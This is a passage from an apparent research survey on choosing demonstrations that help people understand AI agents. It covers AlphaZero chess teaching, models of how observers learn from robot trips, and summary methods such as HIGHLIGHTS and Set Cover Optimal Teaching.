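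One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn in front of the king, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance created a weakness that made a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what the concept's puzzles had in common.

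The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight concepts improved, three stayed level and two got worse, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The true gain could then be anywhere from close to zero to about 1.5 puzzles per concept.

Even if the gain is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have just prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. Although the researchers divided the puzzles at random, differences in difficulty could also have affected the scores. A group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to distinguish learning the concepts from general improvement.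 The researchers made that comparison with the network but not with people, and the network trained on a concept's examples also got better at random positions. The grandmasters' improvement could likewise have been partly general. The researchers fairly describe the study as a proof of concept.

The chess result suggests a qualification to the theory of Popowski and colleagues. The queen sacrifice was not available to the grandmaster beforehand, and nobody had a short name for the concept behind it, yet a few worked examples seem to have helped. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that what is compact depends on expertise, and note that chess experts remember groups of pieces where novices remember single ones. A world champion may be able to form a new concept from four puzzles that would mean nothing to a beginner. An engineer therefore can't assume that examples that worked for colleagues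 will work for the public.

### Later attempts

More recent work has proposed better ways of teaching such concepts but has done little to test them on people. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a model could teach a superhuman chess concept in conversation, giving examples and setting quizzes to find gaps in a person's understanding. The final test would be whether the person can recognise the concept in new positions. This would give people the feedback that the grandmasters lacked between puzzles, but it is only a proposal. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) presents ways for a program to learn chess strategies that players could use, and notes that researchers have studied how programs learn such strategies much more than whether players understand them.

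*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) did test people, on the problem of finding a fault in an electrical circuit. This problem has a known best strategy, which is to choose the test that rules out the most possible locations. The study compared people who had to work out the strategy from examples, people who read explanations written by a language model, and people who read short explanations by an expert. It concluded that the language model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy, and that automatic scores of their quality were a poor guide to what people learned.

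The largest body of evidence comes from the board game Go, where professionals have studied with superhuman programs since AlphaGo beat a top player in 2016. A 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), found that human play had improved. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another. Since 2016, professionals have kept more of the board unsettled at once, much as the strongest programs do. They don't seem to have done this by copying superficial habits such as playing far from the previous move.

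But the increase began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, and the study has no comparison group of professionals who avoided the programs. It therefore can't show how much players learned from the programs. The players also had years of regular training with the programs, whereas each grandmaster in the chess study saw a few dozen puzzles.

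## Modelling what the observer expects

An engineer with an hour to explain the delivery robot can show people perhaps a dozen of its trips. To choose them well, the engineer has to predict what people will conclude from each one, which depends on how they learn. Someone who infers the robot's rewards may need only two trips, one around mud and one through it, to see roughly how heavily the robot is penalised for crossing mud. A person who learns by imitating the robot may take the trip through mud for an exception, and would need examples from several kinds of map.

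A learner model is a set of assumptions about what observers believe at the start and how each demonstration changes those beliefs. Researchers have proposed several, but none fits every observer.

### Exact and approximate reasoners

The simplest model is an observer who does inverse reinforcement learning perfectly. This observer starts with every possible set of reward weights and rejects any under which the robot's behaviour would not have been optimal. The two-action detour rules out weights that penalise mud less than two actions, and the drive through the mud rules out weights that penalise it more than four. After both demonstrations, the observer knows that driving through the mud is as bad as taking between two and four actions.

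People can't reason this precisely, partly because they can't distinguish a perfect route from a slightly worse one. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tested whether a teacher does better by assuming a less capable observer. They wanted passengers to anticipate a simulated autonomous car, whose reward function balanced distance from other cars against features such as acceleration and turning. They described the passenger's beliefs with Bayes' rule:

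P(weights | demonstrations) ∝ P(weights) × P(demonstrations | weights)

The first term on the right is how likely the passenger thought those weights were beforehand. The second is how likely the car's behaviour would seem if it had those weights. For an exact reasoner, the second term is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for those weights and 0 otherwise. One kind of approximate reasoner keeps any weights whose best path is close enough to the path the car took. Another never rejects any weights, but treats them as less likely the further apart the two paths are. Huang and colleagues measured closeness by the difference in reward, by the physical distance between the paths, or by whether both followed the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car.

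The choice of observer model greatly affected the lesson. A teacher that assumed the observer reasoned exactly needed to show only one of the 21,216 available traffic situations. Every other candidate set of weights would have produced a path that differed at least slightly in that situation, so seeing it once would in theory rule them all out.

Huang and colleagues then taught 161 people, each with examples chosen for the exact model or for one of five approximate ones. In six new situations, participants picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence, which counted against them if they were wrong. Participants scored highest when the examples were chosen by assuming that people reject a set of weights only when its path looks clearly different from the one they saw. They scored significantly higher than those taught on the exact model (p = 0.025), while most of the other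 approximate models did little better than the exact one. But the researchers chose this model from the five after seeing the scores. Correcting for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.125, so the result is suggestive at best.

A follow-up compared these lessons with eight random situations, as if the passenger had simply watched whatever the car encountered. The best approximate model did better than the random examples, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and the exact model's single example seemed to do worse than random.

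The researchers found a likely reason in the mistakes. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge ahead. They did worse on merges behind another car than people who had seen neither kind of merge. When the researchers added examples until every strategy had appeared, the best model's lesson did beat the random one (p = 0.049, again without correction for multiple comparisons), but random examples that covered every strategy did not. Huang and colleagues concluded that reward inference alone doesn't capture how people generalise. Passengers may partly copy what they have seen, or first guess the strategy and then the path.

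### Observers who copy

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) examines policy summaries, which are small sets of demonstrations meant to convey an agent's overall behaviour. It compares learners that imitate the agent with learners that infer its reward, first in simulation and then with people. An imitator predicts the agent's action on a new map by recalling the most similar map and choosing the same action.

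The simulations covered a grid world, the game Pac-Man and a simulator of HIV treatment. In each, the researchers built one summary for an imitator and one for a reward-inferring learner, and gave both summaries to both learners. Learners predicted the agent's actions much better from the summary built for them, except in two cases where a mismatch did no harm. With the grid-world summaries that the researchers later used with people, the simulated reward-inferring learner correctly predicted 91% of unseen moves from its own summary and 20%, no better than guessing, from the imitator's. The simulated imitator scored 63% with its own summary and 24% with the other.

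The researchers then showed 147 people one of these summaries, or one from the HIV simulator, and asked them to predict nine further actions and describe how they made their predictions. With the HIV simulator, which showed invented blood tests as bar charts, 78% described imitation and only one person described inferring what the treatment was for. In the grid world, 27% described reward inference, 15% described imitation, and the rest of the answers were too vague to classify. People seem to reason differently in different settings, and Lage and colleagues suggest that they fall back on imitation when a subject is unfamiliar.

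Matching the summary to the learner helped people only in the HIV treatment task. They were right 45% of the time with the imitator's summary and 33% with the other (guessing would give 25%). Even there, the layout may account for some of the difference, because the imitator's summary showed separate cases and the other showed sequences.

In the grid world, participants' accuracy was almost the same with either summary, at 38% and 37%. People who described reward inference were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. This doesn't show that reward inference caused the better predictions, because more able participants may have been more likely both to think about rewards and to predict well. Even among those who described reward inference, the summary built for it made no difference. One possible reason is that people focused on the wrong features. Some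 thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours of the squares mattered.

### Tracking beliefs during a lesson

A model of the observer that is fixed before the lesson can't adjust when the observer misunderstands a demonstration. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore uses a particle filter to update its model after every demonstration and every test answer. Each particle is a reward function that the observer might believe the system has, and its weight is the probability that the observer believes this.

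A small version shows how an update works. Leave out recharging, fix the cost of an action at 1, and suppose the observer might think that mud costs 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8. Each of these five particles starts with a weight of 0.20. The robot then makes its two-action detour, which makes sense only if mud costs at least 2. Particles that fit the demonstration keep their weight. The others lose some, according to how badly they fit:

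multiplier = e^(2s), where s = (m − 2) ÷ √(5 × (m² + 1))

Here m is the penalty for mud. The 2 in the exponent sets how much people learn from each demonstration. The square root appears because Lee and colleagues compare the proportions between weights, not their size. Dividing the results by their total makes them add up to 1 again.

| Cost of mud | Weight before | Multiplier | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
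| 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 |

The particles at 5 and 8 now hold 54% of the weight. Someone with either belief would expect the robot to take a four-action detour, so a trip straight through the mud is likely to surprise this observer. That makes it a good candidate for the next demonstration.

Suppose the next step is a test instead, and the observer predicts that the robot will drive through mud to avoid a two-action detour. That answer makes sense only if mud costs 2 or less. An exact reasoner could not give it, because the demonstration has already ruled out every cost below 2. After this answer, the particle filter raises the combined weight of the particles at 0 and 1 from 19% to 27%.

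Reweighting fails if earlier evidence has left almost no particles that fit the observer's answer. For example, nearly all the particles may represent an observer who thinks mud carries a large penalty, when the observer answers as if it carried none. If the total weight before rescaling falls below a threshold, the program resets by adding new particles, mostly ones that fit the answer. Lee and colleagues adapted this step from a method for robots that someone has moved without warning. The program also replaces its particles from time to time so that a few don't hold most of the weight.

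The formula can imply very slow learning from a demonstration that ought to be informative, as the small version shows. If the robot drives through the mud to avoid a four-action detour, an exact reasoner drops the beliefs that mud costs 5 or 8. In the particle filter, the combined weight of those beliefs falls only from 54% to 50%. The formula depends only on proportions, so it treats costs of 3, 5 and 8 as similar and barely penalises the wrong ones. The full method compares each demonstration with several alternatives and may react more strongly.

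Nobody has yet shown that the particle filter tracks people's beliefs accurately. Lee's best-taught group learned with it and had low regret. But no group received the same tests, feedback and extra demonstrations with a cruder learner model, so we can't tell from that result what the particle filter contributed. A more direct check would be to measure how often the filter predicts a person's next test answer. Lee also gave everyone the same learning rate, and suggests fitting it to groups or individuals in future.

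### What observers bring with them

Observers also tend to assume that an AI system will reach the same conclusions they do, which is called belief projection. For example, people who recognise a picture of a dog tend to assume that the system will recognise it too.

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Folke, Shafto and colleagues studied belief projection by asking people to predict an image classifier's output. Without explanations, people predicted the classifier better when it was right than when it was wrong, and the gap was wider for familiar categories. Projection would produce this pattern, because people who know the right answer and expect the AI to give it will predict correctly whenever the AI is right. Projection also explains why Hase and Bansal took care to test people on cases where the model was often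 wrong.

Projection is a particular problem for anyone looking for faults. An engineer who can easily tell a shadow from mud may never think to check whether the robot can.

Yang and colleagues tried to correct projection with Bayesian teaching, which treats the observer as a Bayesian learner who starts from such prior beliefs. The method estimates how far each small set of training images would move the observer towards the classifier's actual judgement, and selects the sets that should move them furthest. The selected examples improved people's predictions. That alone is weak evidence for the learner model, since many other examples might have helped too, but the model also predicted which examples people would prefer and which would make their predictions worse. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* takes this as strong evidence that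 the choice of examples affects understanding. The most convincing result is that the model could identify harmful examples, and nobody has reported a comparable check for the models of reward inference described above. But predicting the label of one image is much simpler than predicting a robot's route, where each action affects the next.

A robot's appearance may also affect what people assume about it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. The robots were a machine with a gripper on an arm, the small humanoid Nao, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Participants read descriptions of ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they expected it to give for each.

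The researchers counted an explanation as human-like if it implied a mental capacity, such as knowing, wanting or perceiving. The share of human-like explanations was 64% for the gripper robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. People also expected the more human-looking robots to refer less often to sensors and other technology or to their user's instructions. Only two of the 1,800 answers mentioned an alternative the robot had rejected, which fits Miller's point that people usually leave the contrast unspoken.

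The effect of appearance was small (a correlation of 0.18), and the study was exploratory and did not correct for its many comparisons. It used only one robot at each level, so other differences between the three could explain the effect. The researchers also defined human-like broadly, counting "The fridge was empty" as perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire, though people might say the same of a simple appliance. The high overall percentages are therefore weak evidence that people believe these robots have minds. The shift away from sensors is more relevant to teaching. If people think of a robot as seeing mud rather than detecting it with a camera, they may be slower to suspect a camera fault.

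### Do people infer rewards at all?

Lee's teaching method assumes that people infer rewards, but his own data cast doubt on this. At the end of each task, he asked participants to guess the reward weights and checked only the signs, which show whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. After watching a fixed series of demonstrations of the delivery robot, 34 people had the signs right and 32 had them wrong. The best result, from the group with full feedback, was 40 right and 28 wrong. Across three groups and two tasks, 54% of the answers were right. Lee had expected far fewer errors, and concluded that people probably don't work through inverse reinforcement learning as his model does.

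These figures are not as bad as they look. The totals suggest that Lee gave each person a single mark for the signs of all three weights together. If so, random guessing would succeed one time in eight. Participants also saw abstract coloured shapes in place of mud and batteries, so common sense could not help them. They had clearly learned something about the rewards, though much less than a learner competent at inferring rewards would have.

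The result from Lee's second task, in which an agent could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently, is harder to reconcile with the model. The group with full feedback had about half the regret of the group that watched a fixed series (0.33 compared with 0.62), but was no better at giving the signs of the rewards (37 of 68 compared with 36 of 66). So teaching can improve people's predictions without making them better at stating the rewards. Lee suspects that the harder task led people to rely more on imitation.

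Comments from one of his earlier studies suggest that people mix the two approaches. Two coders independently sorted 17 comments by the kind of reasoning they showed. They agreed that three described reward inference and three described imitation, and either disagreed about the other eleven or found them unclear. One participant wrote a comment of each kind, describing how they memorised the moves for each level and wondering how yellow squares affected the score.

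People may also overlook options that a learner model assumes they will consider. In early versions of his tasks, Lee let the agent quit when finishing was not worthwhile. The program treated quitting like any other action, but participants struggled with it, perhaps because they were focused on how to finish the task and did not consider whether to finish it at all. Lee eventually removed the option.

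Defenders of reward inference have two good replies. First, Huang and colleagues argue that passengers need only a rough, implicit sense of a car's trade-offs, not the ability to write down its reward function. A question about signs might not detect that sense. Second, a learner model can be useful without being true, as long as it ranks demonstrations in roughly the right order. In simulation, Huang and colleagues found that examples chosen for an observer who compares paths by physical distance also worked well for observers who reasoned in other ways.

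But a rough model can also do harm. The exact model led to a lesson of one example, which seemed to teach people less than random examples did, and the wrong kind of summary lowered the scores of Lage's participants on HIV treatment by 12 percentage points. It is safer to underestimate observers than to overestimate them, because underestimating them usually just adds a few redundant demonstrations. The engineer could also ask a few colleagues to predict some of the robot's routes and explain how they did it. If they talk about the penalty for crossing mud, the engineer can concentrate on trips that show the limits of that penalty. If they talk about maps that look alike, the lesson should include at least one example of everything the robot might do.

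## Selecting informative demonstrations

After learning roughly how colleagues reason about the delivery robot, the engineer has to pick a dozen trips to show them. A random dozen would mostly show the robot driving along clear pavement, which they could have predicted anyway. Researchers have two main ways to choose more informative demonstrations. One is to pick moments when the agent's choice makes a big difference to its reward, and the other is to pick demonstrations that would most change what the observer believes. The first method needs no model of the observer and works with quite complex agents. The second takes more computation, but it can teach trade-offs that the first would miss.

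### Moments when a lot is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018) introduced the best-known method of selecting demonstrations by stakes in *HIGHLIGHTS*. They compare their summaries to the videos sports scouts make of players, but intend the summaries to include failures as well as successes.

The method relies on action values, usually written Q. An action's value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Amir and Amir score the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

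importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

Suppose the delivery robot also loses 50 for driving into traffic. In one hypothetical situation, it is waiting at the kerb of a busy road. In another, it has reached the turning for a bridge, and the next bridge is far away.

| Moment | Best action | Second-best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | Wait: −8 | Follow the pavement: −9 | Drive out: −58 | 50 |
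| Bridge | Cross: −10 | Go on to the next bridge: −22 | Turn back: −24 | 14 |

The kerb scores higher, so it would go into the summary first.

The HIGHLIGHTS program builds a summary by simulating the agent and scoring each state as it comes up. It keeps a fixed number of short clips, each centred on one important state. When a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, its clip replaces the clip of that state. In the original experiments, the program ran 50 games and kept five clips. Each clip was 40 steps long so that viewers could see what led up to the important state and what followed.

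A summary built this way can be repetitive. If the summary has room for only two clips and the robot reaches a second kerb with a score of 48, the second kerb replaces the bridge. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. It compares the second kerb's 48 with the first kerb's 50 and leaves the second kerb out, so the bridge stays.

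Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use a similar idea in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. To measure this, they subtract the *average* value of the actions from the best value, which gives 17 for the kerb and about 9 for the bridge. To avoid repetition, they group similar critical states and show the most critical one from each group.

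They also give a second definition, which needs only the agent's action probabilities. A state is critical if the agent almost always takes the same action there. This works only if the agent varies its actions when little is at stake, so they trained their agents to act as randomly as possible without losing much reward. With ordinary training, an agent might settle on a single action in each state, making every state look critical. They still found action values more reliable, because an agent can learn to look random in ways that have no effect, such as varying a steering command that is already past its limit.

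Although these formulas are similar, the choice of comparison can reverse the ranking. The kerb scores highly only because the worst action there is one the robot would never consider. If we compare the best action with the second-best instead, the kerb scores 1 and the bridge 12. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score is too sensitive to the worst action, especially when an agent has many options.

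### How well people judged agents from these summaries

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three programs that played Pac-Man. The programs had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two programs side by side and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The summaries showed clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, or clips from the start of play.

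The odds of choosing the better program were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the programs trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the programs trained for 200 and 2,000 games. People thought the stronger program was reckless, apparently because it took more risks early in the game.

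A second experiment, with 48 people, added the variant that avoids repetition. The variant beat the original only on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker programs, where it raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold. People often explained that they had seen the weakest program get caught by a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, this time on every comparison.

This is good evidence that people can tell a strong player from a weak one by watching important moments. But nobody had to predict what a program would do next, so the result is more relevant to the warehouse manager choosing between robots than to the driver or the engineer.

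Huang and colleagues studied whether people trust an agent only when they should. They first showed 72 people hand-picked critical states from the game Pong, some of which contained errors. Trust fell sharply when people saw the agent make a wrong move, but not significantly when the agent failed to treat an important situation as critical, which people could discover only by noticing that the situation was missing. With about 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Nearly half of those who saw the agent handle every critical state correctly still wanted to take over in similar states.

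In the main study, 60 people learned about two simulated self-driving cars. The cars crashed almost equally often, but the less well-trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations. People saw either ten critical states from each car, a minute of driving, or about ten random moments. They then said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations. Those who had seen critical states were more inclined to take over from the less well-trained car (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not distinguish between the cars.

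However, people who had seen critical states were also less willing than the others to take over from either car. The worse car failed in at least two of the test situations, so some of their extra confidence in it was probably misplaced. Critical states helped people compare the cars, but someone who has to take over also needs to know when each car will fail.

### Whether dramatic moments misrepresent ordinary behaviour

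An observer who has watched ten near misses may get a distorted idea of what the robot usually does. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice by a single event. They recommend that summaries include how likely each situation is, which their own summaries did not.

Huang and colleagues argue that people don't need to know what an agent does in most situations, because the outcome is much the same whatever it does. This argument is convincing for a passenger, who cares mainly about crashes. It is less convincing for a co-worker who meets the robot in the same corridor every day and wants to keep out of its way, because the side the robot passes on matters to the co-worker even though it may hardly affect the robot's reward.

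Ordinary footage can mislead too, which helps the case for showing dramatic moments. The opening clips from Pac-Man made the best program look careless, and people could not tell the better car from the worse one by watching random moments of driving.

Other researchers have looked for a compromise. To identify behaviour worth showing, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds measures of how frequent, uncertain, predictable or contradictory a situation is. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) repeats its main study with randomly sampled states, to reflect typical behaviour. The researchers had also tried selecting states by differences in action values, but this did not suit their aim of showing what would follow if the agent took a different action. In the states selected this way, the agent returned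 to its original path almost immediately, so the two paths looked nearly the same. The researchers note that this depends on how easily an agent can recover from a mistake.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared important states with frequent ones in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Participants had to work out what different agents prioritised, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. The researchers report that important states helped people understand agents playing Pac-Man, but report no such benefit for agents driving on a simulated highway. Breaking down the reward an agent expected from each action helped more than the choice of states did.

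On this evidence, showing important moments is a sensible default for comparing agents or checking their safety. The engineer could also include two or three typical trips and label every clip with how often its situation arises. This would take little extra work and largely address the objection.

A harder problem is that the agent's own values determine what counts as important. If the robot has not learned that traffic is dangerous, it will value driving out almost as highly as waiting, and the summary will omit the kerb. Huang and colleagues want observers to treat such an omission as a warning, but the Pong study gives little reason to expect they will. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents. The engineer can also list dangerous situations and check that each one appears, whatever its score.

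Selecting by stakes can also miss the trips that reveal most about an agent's priorities. When the robot takes a two-action detour, its route incurs a total penalty of 6 instead of 7. That difference of 1 is negligible beside the difference of 50 at the kerb, so the summary would omit the detour. But close decisions like this one show how heavily the robot weighs mud against extra actions. To find them, the engineer has to consider which possible priorities each trip would rule out.

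### Reward functions that fit a demonstration

A demonstration's behaviour equivalence class is the set of all reward functions under which the behaviour it shows would be best, so the demonstration can't be used to tell them apart.

The robot's two trips past mud showed earlier that crossing it costs as much as two to four actions. To derive that range, let *a* be the cost of an action and *m* the cost of crossing mud. On the first map, the robot takes six actions to go round when it could have taken four and crossed the mud. For this to be its best route, the detour must cost no more than the alternative:

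6a ≤ 4a + m, so m ≥ 2a

On the second map, the detour would take eight actions, and the robot goes straight through the mud:

4a + m ≤ 8a, so m ≤ 4a

The same method works for any reward function that is a weighted sum of features. It counts how often each feature occurs on the route the robot took and on the route the robot rejected, and requires the first route's total reward to be at least as high as the second's.

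We can picture each possible set of weights as a point in space. Each inequality rules out every point on one side of a straight boundary. A demonstration is more informative when it rules out more of the space. Neither of these two trips involves a charging station, so they don't rule out any weight for recharging.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses equivalence classes to look for the smallest set of demonstrations that would teach an agent's whole policy. This is a form of machine teaching, which means choosing the examples that best teach a known target to a learner whose way of learning is also known.

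The learner does not have to find the exact weights. Someone who believes that mud costs 2.5 is wrong, but will correctly predict every trip on which the robot faces one patch of mud, because detours on a grid always add an even number of actions. It is enough for the learner to end up somewhere in the equivalence class of the whole policy. Brown and Niekum therefore choose demonstrations that together rule out everything outside that class. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, has five steps:

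1. Work out the agent's best policy. For every state and action, count the features the agent would collect by taking that action and then following the policy.
2. Turn these counts into inequalities, as in the mud example. Together they define the policy's equivalence class.
3. Remove any inequality that the others make redundant. If mud costs at most 4, there is no need to show that it costs at most 6.
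4. Generate a demonstration from each possible starting point and list the inequalities it establishes.
5. Choose the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

Suppose that four inequalities remain after the third step. Mud costs at least 2 and at most 4, and recharging is worth at least 2 and at most 4. The engineer has four possible trips:

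| Trip | What the robot does | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Takes a two-action detour round mud | Mud costs at least 2 |
| B | Crosses mud to avoid a four-action detour | Mud costs at most 4 |
| C | Takes one two-action detour round mud and another to recharge | Mud costs at least 2; recharging is worth at least 2 |
| D | Crosses mud and passes up a charger, each time to avoid a four-action detour | Mud costs at most 4; recharging is worth at most 4 |

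The algorithm chooses C and D, in either order, and then stops. Choosing the demonstration that adds the most each time does not always produce the smallest set, but Brown and Niekum prove a limit on how far the result can be from the smallest if the demonstrations contain no errors.

Set Cover Optimal Teaching was also much faster than an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which adds demonstrations until the estimated volume of remaining weights stops shrinking. On 20 random grids with eight features, Set Cover Optimal Teaching took about a second, while the earlier algorithm took between nine minutes and nearly three hours per grid, depending on how precisely it estimated the volume. Even with the most precise estimates, a simulated learner taught by the earlier algorithm chose the wrong action in about 19% of states, compared with 0.7% for Set Cover Optimal Teaching.

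One reason for the difference is that two actions can be equally good. If the robot demonstrates both, the remaining weights must give them exactly equal values. Those weights lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the earlier method stops as though nothing were left to teach.

Brown and Niekum also designed a learner that uses the fact that a teacher chose its demonstrations. It looks for reward functions that make the demonstrations both optimal and well chosen, so it also learns from what the teacher left out. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster from informative demonstrations than a standard learner did. People may reason the same way. If the engineer says the trips were specially selected, and none of them includes a charging station, observers may conclude that recharging doesn't matter.

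### Comparing the robot with routes nobody expects

Set Cover Optimal Teaching has a weakness when the learner is a person. It finds its inequalities by comparing the robot's route, at each step, with alternatives in which the robot takes one different action and then follows its best policy from there. People are unlikely to think this way, since they usually have one or two whole alternative routes in mind.

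Lee and colleagues show the problem on a map with two patches of mud. The robot goes straight ahead, but a person would expect it to avoid mud altogether. One of the one-action alternatives avoids mud at first and later drives through it. No reward function of the kind the robot uses would produce that route, so a person trying to understand the robot would not predict it.

This can make a demonstration look less informative than it is. Suppose the robot crosses mud because the only way round would take six extra actions. Someone who thought mud cost 8 would be surprised, and would learn that it costs at most 6. But if the robot took one step towards the detour, its best option would then be to turn back and cross the mud, for a total cost of 9 instead of the detour's 10. The algorithm therefore compares two routes through mud, one of them two actions longer, and the comparison shows only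 that extra actions are costly.

The error doesn't arise on every map. Once the robot had taken the first step of a four-action detour, it would do better to finish the detour than to turn back. The algorithm would then make the same comparison as a person and find that the penalty for mud is at most 4.

The algorithm can also overestimate how informative a demonstration is, because it assumes the observer draws every conclusion that follows from changing any one action. Most people would not work through them all.

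Considering several changes at once would bring in more realistic alternatives, but the number of routes grows very quickly. *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the same research, estimates this number as the route's length times the number of possible actions raised to the power of the number of changes. For a robot with six actions, like theirs, an eight-step route has 48 alternatives with one change and 62,208 with five, most of which would add nothing.

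### Starting from the observer's expectations

Lee and colleagues' solution is to generate only the alternatives that the observer might expect. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the set of reward weights that the observer might believe. It can include every possible set of weights, or leave out some that are implausible.
2. Draw a random sample of weights from that set.
3. For each map, find the best route under each sampled set of weights. This is the route that an observer with that belief would predict.
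4. Compare each predicted route with the robot's actual route, and work out which beliefs the difference would rule out.
5. For each possible demonstration, divide the size of the set of beliefs before seeing it by the size afterwards. This ratio is its information gain.
6. Show the demonstration with the largest gain, update the set of beliefs, and go back to the second step. Stop when no demonstration would rule out anything more.

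When several demonstrations are equally informative, the algorithm picks the one that looks most like the previous demonstration and has the least clutter.

Suppose an action costs 1 and the observer thinks mud could cost anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. On the map with the two-action detour, an observer who believes mud costs 1 expects the robot to drive through it, and one who believes it costs 5 or 8 expects the detour. The robot takes the detour, which rules out every cost below 2. The range of possible costs shrinks from 10 to 8, so the gain is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25.

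| Trip shown next | Costs still possible | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two-action detour round one patch | 2 to 10 | 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 |
| Through one patch, avoiding a four-action detour | 2 to 4 | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |
| Another two-action detour round one patch | 2 to 4 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Eight-action detour round three patches in a row | 2.67 to 4 | 2 ÷ 1.33 = 1.5 |

The drive through mud is the most informative trip in this sequence, because under most of the remaining beliefs the robot would have taken a detour. Repeating the first trip rules out nothing and has a gain of 1, the lowest possible. The last trip narrows the range further by showing that three patches cost at least 8 in total. But an observer who knows that mud costs between 2 and 4 can already predict every trip that involves a single patch, so the last trip is worth showing only if the robot will meet several patches together.

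Under these assumptions, the algorithm would not choose the table's order, although that order is sensible for teaching. Showing the drive through mud first would reduce the range from 0–10 to 0–4, a gain of 2.5, twice the gain from the detour. The algorithm would therefore start with the trip that could make a newcomer think the robot doesn't mind mud at all. Both orders leave the same final range.

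The result depends on how we measure the set of beliefs. Lee and colleagues scale each set of weights to the same length, which places it on the surface of a sphere, and measure the area that remains. This means that equal ranges of cost aren't treated as equally likely. With two features, the sphere becomes a circle and the area becomes an arc. A mud cost of *m* lies at the angle whose tangent is *m*, so costs from 0 to 2 take up 63 degrees, while costs from 4 to 10 take up only 8.

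Measured this way, the opening gain is 4.0 for the detour and 1.1 for the drive through mud, so the detour comes first. Neither measure is right for every observer, because each depends on an assumption about which costs a newcomer finds plausible. The engineer can check that assumption by asking a few people to predict some trips before they see any.

Even with the right measure, a large calculated gain doesn't guarantee that people will learn more. When Lee and colleagues tested their demonstrations on people, participants did better on hard questions but worse on easy ones.

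### The cost of computing it, and larger problems

The algorithm has to find a best route for every combination of map and sampled belief. With 200 maps and 20 beliefs, it must find 4,000 routes before it can choose the first demonstration, and up to 4,000 more before each later one. Set Cover Optimal Teaching needs to compute only the robot's own policy, once.

Sampling fewer beliefs would save time, but the algorithm could miss an informative demonstration. In the mud example, the two-action detour teaches something only to observers who think the penalty for mud is less than 2. If none of the sampled beliefs falls in that range, the algorithm will wrongly treat the detour as uninformative. The chance of this is 51% with three samples and about 1% with 20.

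These calculations are manageable on small grids. Lee and colleagues used three grid-based tasks, each with three reward features, and showed people five to seven demonstrations per task. The calculations are much harder for an agent controlled by a neural network, because there may be no quick way to find the best behaviour under a different reward function. The engineer might have to train a new agent for each belief the observer could hold.

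The earlier study of car passengers was not limited to a grid, but its method considers only a fixed list of reward functions. Lee and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that this list must include the true reward function, and that computing time grows with the list's length. Brown and Niekum suggest that their method could handle continuous movement by sampling representative starting points, but they leave this to future work.

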